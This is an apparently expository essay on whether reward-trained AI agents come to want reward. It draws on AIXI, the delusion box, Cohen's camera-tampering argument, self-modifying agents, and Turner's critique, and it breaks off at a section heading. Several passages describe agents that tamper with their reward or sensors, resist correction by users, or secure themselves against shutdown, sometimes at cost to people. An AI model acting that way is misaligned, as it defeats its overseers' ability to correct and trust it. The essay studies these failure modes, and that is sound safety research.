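This assumes that the agent has explored enough to find the box, and a reward maximizer with unusual starting beliefs might never do so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's idea of a *dogmatic prior*. An agent with this prior starts out almost certain that it will never get any more reward if it departs from a particular policy. If the policy is to clear floors, the agent will clear floors and never test the box. It would behave exactly like a robot that wants clear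 floors, even though it wants only reward.

### Agents with other goals

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it counts as success | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in its observation | Yes, to report a reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Yes, to display those observations |
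| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not constantly |

The goal-seeking agent has a task instead of a reward, but this doesn't make it safe, because it judges success only by its observations. A robot of this kind meets its goal when it sees a clear floor, even if the image is fake. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose that clearing the floor takes ten steps, while three fake images are enough to satisfy the goal. If P is the probability the robot assigns to the box existing, success is worth at most 1/2¹⁰ by cleaning and at least P/2³ with the box. The robot therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/128, which is less than 1%. In this example, the goal-seeker deludes itself much more readily than the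 reward-seeker.

Replacing reward with a goal therefore doesn't keep an agent out of the delusion box if the goal is about what the agent observes. Hibbard instead proposes agents whose utility depends on their model of the world, and gives examples that don't delude themselves.

The prediction-seeker uses the box to replace what it observes with something like a blank screen. It learns that it has a box before it learns much else, because every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities by weight. For example, if it initially gives a total weight of 1/8 to worlds with a box and 1/1,024 to the true world, it needs about three mistakes to conclude that there is a box and about ten to identify the true world. It therefore blanks its observations before it learns which world it is in.

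Only the knowledge-seeker has a reason to leave its observations alone, since it learns nothing about the building from pictures it made up. Ring and Orseau's argument about this agent is more limited than their arguments about the others, because it covers only an ideal version that already knows which world it is in. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. The knowledge-seeker also has no particular reason to clear a floor, except to find out what is under the trash.

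Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, except that the reward-seeker changes only its reward and leaves the rest of its observation intact, so it can still see and reason about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world, and Ring and Orseau think these two agents resemble human drug users more closely.

A reward-seeker that can still see and plan may act on the world outside its box. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, and the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" whose box always reports a reward of 0. An ideal reward-seeker that controls the box gets the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction-seeker also has to look at the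 world to avoid danger, but it risks a wrong prediction whenever it looks.

### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Ring and Orseau supplied the delusion box for convenience. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (AI Magazine, 2022) that a capable agent would look for something similar on its own.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Conversation with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. After a while, the agent has two hypotheses about where its reward comes from:

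- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

The number on the box has always matched the number the camera sees, so nothing in the agent's past favors either hypothesis. But the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it writes 1 on the paper, it will get a reward of 1, whatever the box shows. It will then drop the hypothesis about the box and try to maximize the number the camera sees.

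Whether the test is worth making depends on how long the agent expects to benefit. Suppose it earns 0.6 a step by improving the world, it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, and the test costs it five steps without reward, or 3 in total. If the camera hypothesis is right, each later step will bring 1 instead of 0.6. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 995 = 3.98, so the agent should make the test. With 100 steps left, the expected gain is 0.38, so it shouldn't. (These numbers are invented.)

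In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It isn't heavily biased from the start toward the hypothesis that the designers intended.
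4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to take control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent will come to pursue the number the camera records. The other two assumptions make the agent dangerous, because it would keep using resources to protect the camera. Cohen gives the example of an agent that could raise its chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. It would do so however much this harmed everyone else. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the article, the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it.

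One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent would bother with all this when it could just change a number in its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so it would need to secure the computer as well.

### Which assumptions carry the argument

The assumption about bias matters most to the question of what the agent wants. Cohen thinks it fails for a program that plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that evaluates chess games, so a rational program would spend no effort on that theory. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the hypothesis about the camera adds little complexity.

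The podcast's other host asked whether the designers could teach the agent that the paper doesn't count, for example by holding it up a few times during training. Cohen imagined them pressing a button each time to mark the reward as wrong. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is the number in the camera *unless someone presses the button*, which fits its past observations just as well. Enough such corrections might make the unwanted hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to study this.

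The assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting fails for agents that care only about the next few rewards, since a test would use up much of the time that matters to them. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, but doubts that anyone would build one by accident.

Tampering in this experiment also requires that the agent count the number it receives as success, a condition that is easy to miss because it is part of the agent's definition. After the test with the paper, this agent concludes that its reward was the number in the camera all along. An agent of the kind that paul dfr described, which treats the signal as evidence of something else it cares about, would conclude from the same test that the paper had made its signal unreliable, and would remove the paper.

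### Whether real systems resemble AIXI

Turner makes the main objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner accepts that AIXI is "explicitly a reward-maximizer" but knows of no real training process that would produce it in the limit. Training adjusts whatever a network was doing when it earned reward, and this needn't make the network compare futures by how much reward they contain.

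Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. One such algorithm passes the drug's high value back, step by step, to the agent's current state, until the agent sets off to get it. But the guarantees depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once. An AI that did this would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent doesn't explore that way and won't necessarily discover the drug.

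Cohen's reply concerns agents that have to work out what to do as they go. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to observe something, such as the score, to learn what to aim for in each game. It could then interfere with whatever it observes. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

This argument seems to me good for agents that keep facing new tasks, but weak for a robot that only clears floors. Cohen concedes that it is weak for narrowly trained systems, and also thinks that an agent that no longer sees its reward after training may be unable to run the test. Cohen takes "the program believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "the program just wants to win at chess" to mean the same thing. On that reading, much of the disagreement with Turner is about how strongly training biases a system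 toward its task, and we have to study trained systems to settle that.

They also draw different lessons from evolution. Turner points out that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet few people make that their goal, so selecting agents for reward needn't produce agents that want it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can respond only to what has happened, so it couldn't prepare people for sperm banks before they existed. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy on imagined situations and correct it before they arose. Better models would then bring trained agents closer to real reward maximizers. But this works only if the imagined situations include ones where pursuing the reward and doing the task require different actions, and if the algorithm then favors pursuing the reward.

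More planning would also narrow the gap, at least if the planner scores futures by reward. Turner agrees that a system that mostly works by explicitly searching for reward is optimizing for reward. AlphaZero, which plays board games by combining a trained network with a search through possible moves, is a harder case. Some of Turner's critics argue that a long enough search would correct the network's mistakes, so the program would give up pieces whenever this made a win more certain. Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength doesn't come from searching for reward directly, and that the network may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with reward.

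### What a defined maximizer can show

AIXI shows that a mind could have its reward signal as its terminal goal without being confused or malfunctioning. Such a mind would knowingly choose the signal over a clear floor. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, but the comparison of total rewards is hard to fault if we grant the goal.

Hutter made reward AIXI's goal by definition, so no experience can change that goal. A reward only adds to AIXI's total and gives it information about the world. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, by contrast, reward edits a person's desires and may leave them desiring something else. A proof about AIXI assumes the goal that is in dispute for rats, people and trained machines, so it can't show whether training with reward will produce an agent that wants reward.

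An ideal planner doesn't have to want reward either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of other utility functions and proves that a best policy still exists.

The result is more useful for ruling goals out. If pleasure were its reward, AIXI would take a drug with no drawbacks, and it would enter Nozick's experience machine if it expected more pleasure inside. Someone who understands and believes such an offer but still declines it is therefore not a pleasure maximizer. Belief matters because the agent with the dogmatic prior also leaves the box alone, but only because it expects to lose all its reward if it tries anything new.

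## A utility maximizer offered a different utility function

AIXI maximizes its reward because Hutter defined it that way. A designer could instead give a machine a utility function about something else, such as the number of paperclips in the world. If the machine later learned to rewrite its own code, it could keep that function or replace it with one that is easier to satisfy.

In a 2015 LessWrong discussion, *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2*, a commenter called pinyaka argued that it would replace the function. pinyaka likes mint chocolate chip ice cream, but with full control over the hardware of the mind wouldn't set out to eat as much of it as possible. The enjoyment comes from a reward circuit, which pinyaka could then set off directly. A superintelligent machine should notice the same thing about itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

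1. Any machine with a goal needs some part that checks whether it is meeting the goal.
2. The machine acts on the output of that part, so its real goal is for the output to be "success".
3. A machine that can rewrite itself can change that part as well as the outside world.
4. Changing the part is almost always easier.
5. So the machine will set the output to "success" and stop making paperclips.

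pinyaka applied this to every kind of goal. If engineers build a robot to shoot blue things with a laser, shooting them is only a means, and the terminal goal is a return value of "true" to the question of whether the laser is hitting something blue. If pinyaka is right, a utility maximizer is just a reward maximizer that produces its own reward signal.

### One hundred paperclips or a new utility function

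Step 2 confuses the evaluator's output with what it evaluates. As another commenter replied about the paperclip maximizer, "it values world states that have a lot of paperclips", not world states in which its goals have been satisfied. The difference is easier to see in two programs that contain the same evaluator, which counts paperclips:

- For each plan, the first program predicts the world that would result, runs the evaluator on that predicted world, and picks the plan with the highest count.
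- For each plan, the second program predicts what its evaluator *will output* after the plan has been carried out, and picks the plan with the highest output.

Suppose each program can either make 100 paperclips, or make none and switch to a utility function that returns 1,000 whatever happens.

| | Make 100 paperclips | Make none and switch |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the present function | 100 | 0 |
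| Score by the function it will have afterward | 100 | 1,000 |

The first program uses the top row and makes the paperclips, while the second uses the bottom row and switches to the new function. If the new function returned a million instead of 1,000, only the bottom row would change, so the first program would still make the paperclips. The offer is a separating choice for utility maximizers, since both programs make paperclips until they receive it.

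pinyaka's argument assumes that every machine with an evaluator works like the second program. The first program does choose by comparing numbers, but a plan gets a higher number only if the program predicts that it will lead to more paperclips. In the terms used earlier for the trash robot, the number is a success metric and the paperclips are the target state.

Brian Tomasik (2014) draws the same distinction by asking whether the agent evaluates an action with the utility function it has before acting or the one it has afterward. If it uses the later function, it can choose an action that rewrites the function to give that action the highest possible score. If it uses the earlier one, it can't cheat so easily, because it will predict that the rewrite would make it stop working toward what it now values, and so count the rewrite as a serious loss.

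For most of the discussion, pinyaka doubted that anyone could build the first program. A machine that cares about paperclips has to compare the world with the world it wants, and pinyaka thought it would then care about the result of the comparison. Another commenter answered with a toy design in which the machine keeps a simulation of the world, its sensors keep the simulation accurate, and its utility function counts the paperclip-shaped objects in the simulation. This machine wouldn't fool its sensors, because it would predict no extra paperclips from doing so.

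pinyaka finally gave up the argument after reading parts of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which sets out an order for evaluating goals and subgoals in which wireheading counts as a failed strategy. This settles whether such a machine is possible, but not whether anyone would end up building one. Others in the discussion pointed out that stories about paperclip maximizers simply assume a machine whose goals survive its own self-improvement, and they regarded that as an unsolved problem.

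### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. A system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working toward it. Goal preservation is therefore an instrumental goal, and it should appear whatever the terminal goal is.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function, which overestimates what a real machine could do. They found that whether the agent keeps its original function depends on which utility function it uses to score a plan and who it assumes will choose its later actions.

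Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, the maximum. Say that the agent averages 0.5 a step by playing well, that it would average 0.1 if it moved carelessly, and that its discount rate is 0.9, so an average of *x* a step is worth 10*x* in total. (These numbers are invented.)

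| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Keep playing | Type the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either its present or its future self | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its future self | 5 | 1 |

The *hedonistic* agent types the command. Afterward every move seems perfect to it, so it has no reason to play well, and it may care only about surviving to enjoy its score. This is the machine pinyaka describes. Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing the constant function is an optimal policy for it.

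The *ignorant* agent doesn't consider that a new utility function would change how it plays. It expects to play good chess either way, so it is indifferent to the change and might type the command by accident. A designer who treats the agent as separate from its environment is likely to build this kind of agent, because the agent then plans without considering how its actions might affect itself. An ignorant Mars rover, for example, might drive into a rock and damage its own computer.

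The *realistic* agent predicts that its future self would be content with any move and would therefore lose more games. It judges those losses by its current utility function, so it does not use the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will also choose optimally by the original utility function. That function doesn't need to include a penalty for self-modification, which is useful because a blanket penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster.

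Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains. But this rule also keeps an ignorant agent from changing itself, because such an agent never sees a strict gain in changing. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule, so a realistic agent may change itself when two options tie, but only in ways that score no worse by its original function. For example, a machine that could never make another paperclip might switch to the function that returns 1,000, because switching and not switching would score the same by its original function.

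They also concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is the aim they gave the agents. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that *every* self-modifying machine must come to want its evaluator's output, but it can't establish which of the three kinds of agent a given machine is.

The theorem also does not show that a realistic agent wants something other than reward, because an agent can preserve the goal of getting reward. The chess agent's original utility function is the reward it receives. A realistic version would refuse to change that function, but it might well alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

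### Judging the future by today's reward function

A system that learns from reward can also be built to resist this kind of temptation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the method *current-reward-function optimization* and credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing it for a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. An ordinary reward maximizer planning at step *k* tries to maximize the first of these sums, and an agent of the new kind tries to maximize the second:

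- Σ Rₜ(sₜ), which scores each future state *s* with the reward function that will be in place at that time
- Σ Rₖ(sₜ), which scores every future state with the reward function in place now

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent walks past a human user. Two tiles also control the reward function, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each time the agent steps on a tile, the reward for that item flips between +1 and −1.

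| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses today's reward function and foresees that a new one would change its later behavior | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Uses today's reward function and plans as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds |

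The second agent is the realistic agent again, and it preserves its goal, which keeps the user from correcting it. The third closely resembles the ignorant agent, which ignores changes to itself. In 2016 this looked like a defect because the agent could damage itself by accident, but here it lets the user fix a mistake. Some existing algorithms may already differ in this way. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm, may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm, may take them into account.

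This makes the slogan that "agents want reward" even more ambiguous. All three agents have a reward function and maximize a sum of rewards, but only the first would change the function to get a larger number. The other two use it to rank states of the world, as a paperclip maximizer uses its utility function. The second pursues rocks in the goal area, and the third pursues diamonds there once the user has corrected it.

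The proof that the second agent only ever wants to *preserve* its reward function depends on three assumptions, and each could fail in practice:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read it, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts.
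- The reward for a state depends on the state itself, and not on which reward function is in place at the time.

If the first assumption fails, an agent could trade away its goal. Suppose a collector offers the paperclip machine 500 paperclips to adopt a different utility function and checks the machine's code before delivering them. The machine's current function assigns 500 to accepting and 100 to refusing, so it accepts. It gives up its terminal goal because doing so yields more paperclips, which shows that preserving a goal is only a means of achieving it.

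### Goals about what the agent sees

A realistic agent that keeps its utility function may still tamper with the information the function uses. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The car has kept its goal but given its evaluator a false location.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) rejects reward as a goal for advanced machines, on the grounds that human goals don't amount to maximizing expected reward. One alternative, Dewey's *observation-utility maximizer*, assigns a utility to its whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up the rewards it receives. Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* similarly replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function. The LessWrong post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that such a function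 still depends only on what the agent can see, so the agent could alter its input to see good things instead of bringing them about. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box for the same reason.

This objection doesn't apply to every function of this kind, because the history includes the agent's actions. A designer could give the trash robot a utility of 0 for any history in which it covers its camera, however clean the floor looks afterward. As Everitt and colleagues point out, if an agent can reliably do the task by following some fixed rule, there is a function that gives reward only while the agent follows that rule. But a designer who could write down the rule could program the robot to follow it. In practice, designers want the agent to find good plans they haven't thought of, and they can't list in advance every action that counts as cheating.

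Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions to try to solve this problem. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief rather than from anything he can see. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

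One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to a guessing game. A switch is either on or off, and it keeps its setting for four steps before taking a new one at random. At each step the agent guesses the next setting, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches the switch in its model of the world. The agent can normally see the switch, but it can also replace what it sees with anything it chooses.

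If the agent leaves its view alone, it learns each new setting when it appears, so it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it fakes its view, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. An agent that scored its guesses against what it *saw* could fake a match every time and average 1.

The agent in this game looks at the switch only because the switch is unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer gain anything by observing, so it would have no reason either to delude itself or to avoid doing so. Hibbard offers examples rather than a general proof. The designer also has to describe the goal in terms that will match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. For example, if the agent's utility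 is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

The utility function can also stop matching the agent's model later. Suppose the agent represents a 90% chance that the floor is clear and a 10% chance that it is littered as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After an update, its new model might list the same two chances in the opposite order. If the utility function still used the first number as the chance of a clear floor, the agent would then favor litter, although nothing in the building had changed. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model or change its utility function to match the new one.

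Dewey also proposed *value learners*, which are uncertain what their utility function should be and learn about it from experience. *Value learners and wireheading* describes them as judging each possible future by the utility functions they would consider likely *in that future*. This makes them uncomfortably similar to the hedonistic agent. Suppose a trash robot can choose which manager to ask about its job, and one would assign it an easy floor and another a hard one. It might ask the first manager only because it expects a higher score. Whether it does so depends on its learning rules, which could treat the choice of manager as no evidence about what it should value.

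### Errors in judgment

The realistic agent in the proofs never makes a mistake. An agent that understood its situation less well could damage its goals by accident. Tomasik gives two examples: an agent that updates a belief wrongly, and one that doesn't realize a change to its code would corrupt its goals. Hibbard replies to worries about bad models by arguing that such models would cause much simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

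Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much such imperfections could cost in the worst case. Their most worrying agent has accurate beliefs but chooses slightly carelessly, so that each choice may be worse than the best one by up to a small amount ε. By step *t*, its changes to itself could have cost it as much as

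ε/γᵗ⁻¹

of the value it could still have gained from that step on, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the most it could gain from any step on is 10, and the possible loss grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future. A change that will ruin everything from step 67 on lowers the discounted utility, as judged at the first step, by 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01. The agent is careless about losses that small, so it may accept the change. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can accept a change that does its damage sooner.

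An agent that always picks what it thinks is best but has slightly wrong beliefs does better in the long run than the careless agent. By Tětek and colleagues' formula, it could lose about 1.65 out of 10 if its beliefs are off by 0.01. This is much more than the careless agent risks at first, but the loss doesn't grow with time, because the agent with wrong beliefs never accepts a change that it expects to make things worse.

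These are worst cases, not forecasts, and they assume that nobody corrects the agent. They show that the theorem about realistic agents doesn't extend to agents that are almost perfect. But they don't support pinyaka's argument, because the careless agent hasn't discovered that it wanted its evaluator's output all along. It has let its goal change, and the new goal could be almost anything.

Some researchers were not convinced that even ideal machines would avoid wireheading. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded in a 2013 survey of the literature that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many believed such machines would choose not to do it.

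### Parts that improve unevenly

The proofs also treat the agent as a single decision-maker. Stuart Armstrong's post *Superintelligence and wireheading* divides the agent into five parts, one each for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting their results, rating those results, and making the final decision. Armstrong asks what happens if some parts become far more capable than the others.

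A part of the agent could stop working properly when it becomes more powerful. For example, a prediction part with a rough idea of what a human is might start finding humans in rocks and waterfalls after searching through trillions of possibilities. An agent with useless predictions is probably harmless, but if the rating part fails this way while the others still work, the agent will competently pursue nearly random goals.

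The other danger is that the deciding part learns to get high ratings by manipulating the rating part. Suppose the best plan that leaves the rating part alone gets a rating of 7 at each of three steps, for a total of 21. Another plan gets 4 at the first step but rewires the rating part to give 10 at each of the next two, for a total of 24. A deciding part that aims for the highest total rating over time will choose the second plan, even though the current rating part rates it lower.

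A commenter asked why anyone would train the deciding part to improve *future* ratings rather than to pick the best plan now. If it only compared current ratings, the commenter argued, it would choose a plan rated 7 over one rated 4, and nothing would go wrong. The commenter also saw no reason for the other parts to seek more resources, since their job is to solve search and prediction problems and the rating part would still have to approve their plans.

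This is a good reply to the claim that uneven improvement is enough to cause wireheading. Armstrong's case also needs the part that chooses actions to care about later ratings. But a designer could easily produce such a part by training it on the total rating over a long task. The agent as a whole would then have a utility function about the world, while the part that chooses its actions treated the output of that function as a reward signal. The evaluator-output argument would be true of this agent because of how the designer trained that part.

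### A mechanism or a description

Throughout these arguments, "utility function" has meant a part of the machine that scores possible futures before the machine acts. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses the term this way when it describes a future AI with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs". The term can also mean a function that an observer fits to an agent's choices.

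Goal preservation makes sense only if the utility function is a mechanism inside the agent. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. Suppose a machine makes paperclips on Monday, rewrites its evaluator that night, and does nothing from Tuesday on. An observer can fit one function to the whole week that rewards paperclips on Monday and idleness afterward, and according to that function the machine never changed its goal. No machine could fail to preserve its goals in this sense, so predicting that intelligent machines will preserve them would be pointless.

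pinyaka's argument also needs a mechanism, because a machine can't tamper with an evaluator that exists only in an observer's notes. So before either side can say what a machine will do with an offer of a new utility function, they need to know whether it contains something that scores futures, what that part takes as its input, and whether the machine consults it before changing it.

Humans may not have a utility function. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that they have no terminal goals at all, only instrumental goals that refer to each other, or perhaps just behaviors. Engineers can find the utility function of a hand-written planning program in its code, but they can't do this with a neural network trained by reward, because nobody wrote its goals into it.

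## Neural networks trained by reward

Engineers who train a network by reward choose a reward function and a learning algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. We can investigate what such a network pursues by looking at how each reward changes the weights and at what the network does in situations that were not in its training.

### What one reward changes

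Suppose the trash robot comes across a piece of litter and can either pick it up or roll past. A real policy has many weights, but one is enough to show how training works. With a single weight w, the robot picks up the litter with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

When w is 0 this is 50%, and a higher w makes it higher. In a *policy-gradient* method, the robot chooses an action at random according to its probabilities and receives a reward r. The algorithm then changes the weight by

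α × r × (slope of log π)

Here π is the probability the policy gave to the action the robot took, the slope is how fast log π changes as w increases, and α is a learning rate. For this policy, the slope is 1 − p if the robot picked up the litter and −p if it rolled past.

Suppose α is 1, w is 0, and the robot picks up the litter and earns a reward of 1. The weight rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the chance of picking up the next piece rises from 50% to 62%. With a reward of 3, the weight would have risen by 1.5 and the chance to 82%. If the robot had rolled past and earned nothing, the weight would have stayed the same.

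To see what this does on average, let picking up litter earn r₁ and rolling past earn r₀. The robot does the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so with α at 1 the average change is

p × r₁(1 − p) + (1 − p) × r₀(−p) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

This is also the slope of the robot's expected reward, pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, as w changes, so the algorithm tends to move the weight in whichever direction raises expected reward.

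The reward appears in the formula for the update but not in the formula for p. The network takes in a camera image and outputs an action, and the reward only scales the update that follows. A network can therefore keep getting better at earning reward without representing reward anywhere. It might come to represent reward if that helped it choose actions, but the update doesn't require it.

The same formula shows why an action that the robot rarely tries has so little effect on it. Suppose touching the reward wire would give a reward of 100, but the robot touches it only once in a million steps. The average push toward the wire is then about 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for picking up litter when p is 50%. In practice, the robot gets no push toward the wire until it touches it, and there is a 99% chance that it won't do so in 10,000 steps.

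With α at 1, a single accidental touch would raise the weight for touching the wire by about 100 and make the next touch almost certain. Common algorithms are designed to avoid such large changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train the CoinRun and maze agents described below, discourages a single update from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. With that setting, one touch would raise the chance of another from 1 in a million to about 1.2 in a million.

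### Turner's argument

Turner's 2022 essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward, which is the separating choice. Turner expects that networks trained by reward mostly won't be reward optimizers. The central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. When a robot in training picks up litter, those computations are mostly about litter, such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it."
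3. So training mostly builds computations about litter.
4. If the robot later learns that a button delivers reward, it will judge the plan of pressing the button with the computations it already has.
5. Those computations favor getting rid of litter, and pressing the button gets rid of none.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes the button sound attractive. The robot has learned that pressing the button will make it more likely to press the button again, but that isn't an obvious reason to press it.

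Step 2 is the easiest to doubt because it is a guess about what happens inside the network. Turner asks why a robot new to its job would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room. One answer is that reward, unlike blue walls, accompanies success at every task. Turner partly agrees. If a system trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could strengthen a computation about reward, but only the mazes would strengthen a computation about mazes.

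People often argue that because training selects for high reward, it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Selection alone gives no reason to expect one of these aims over another.

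Turner uses evolution as an example of selection for one thing producing creatures that want other things. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay that Vladimir Mikulik adapted from a 2019 talk, points out that if people cared directly about replicating, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs. This example refutes the claim that selecting for something always produces a desire for it, but it is weaker evidence about how often that happens in machines. For nearly all of human history nobody had the idea of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not attach a desire to it, whereas an AI system may well know what reward is.

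The convergence theorems from the discussion of AIXI assume an agent that tries everything, including every drug. Turner's example of a distant drug shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away, while clearing floors gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount rate of 0.99, an algorithm with a complete table of the world assigns the trip a value of 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, and clearing floors a value of 100, so it sends the robot to the drug. A policy-gradient robot has no such table, and if it had to get each of the 100 steps right by a coin toss, it would reach the drug about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

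Turner adds that a robot that already cares about clear floors, and understands how reward would change it, has a reason to avoid the button. The realistic chess agent refused a new utility function for the same reason. But this protects a robot only if it gets its goal and its understanding before it finds the button, so Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach until then.

### The earlier distinction

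Evan Hubinger, Mikulik and three colleagues made the same basic point before Turner's essay, in a 2019 report on learned optimization. Mikulik's essay presents it as the difference between being optimized for something and optimizing for it. A trained network could resemble a bottle cap, which is highly optimized for its job but pursues nothing, or a person, who is optimized for replication but pursues other things.

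Mikulik illustrates this with an imaginary agent that earns reward for finding a maze's exit, which is always a red door. Engineers then freeze its policy and put it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might go to the doors, blunder into walls, or skillfully find the red objects. An agent that goes to the doors and one that finds the red objects have had the same reward, so if we want to say that they have different goals, the goals must belong to their policies.

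*Utility ≠ Reward* also argues that a policy can't be pursuing reward, because it has no direct access to reward when it chooses. This argument is less convincing, because a mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck has no direct access to his future either, only an idea of it. A policy that had an idea of reward could pursue reward in the same way, whether or not it was given the reward value.

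Some contributors to the 2019 report told Turner that it already contained the essay's main idea. Turner replied that the report still called reward an "objective", and that this had misled people. Turner and the contributors seem to have agreed about how training works and disagreed mainly about which description of it does less harm.

### The agent that ran past the coin

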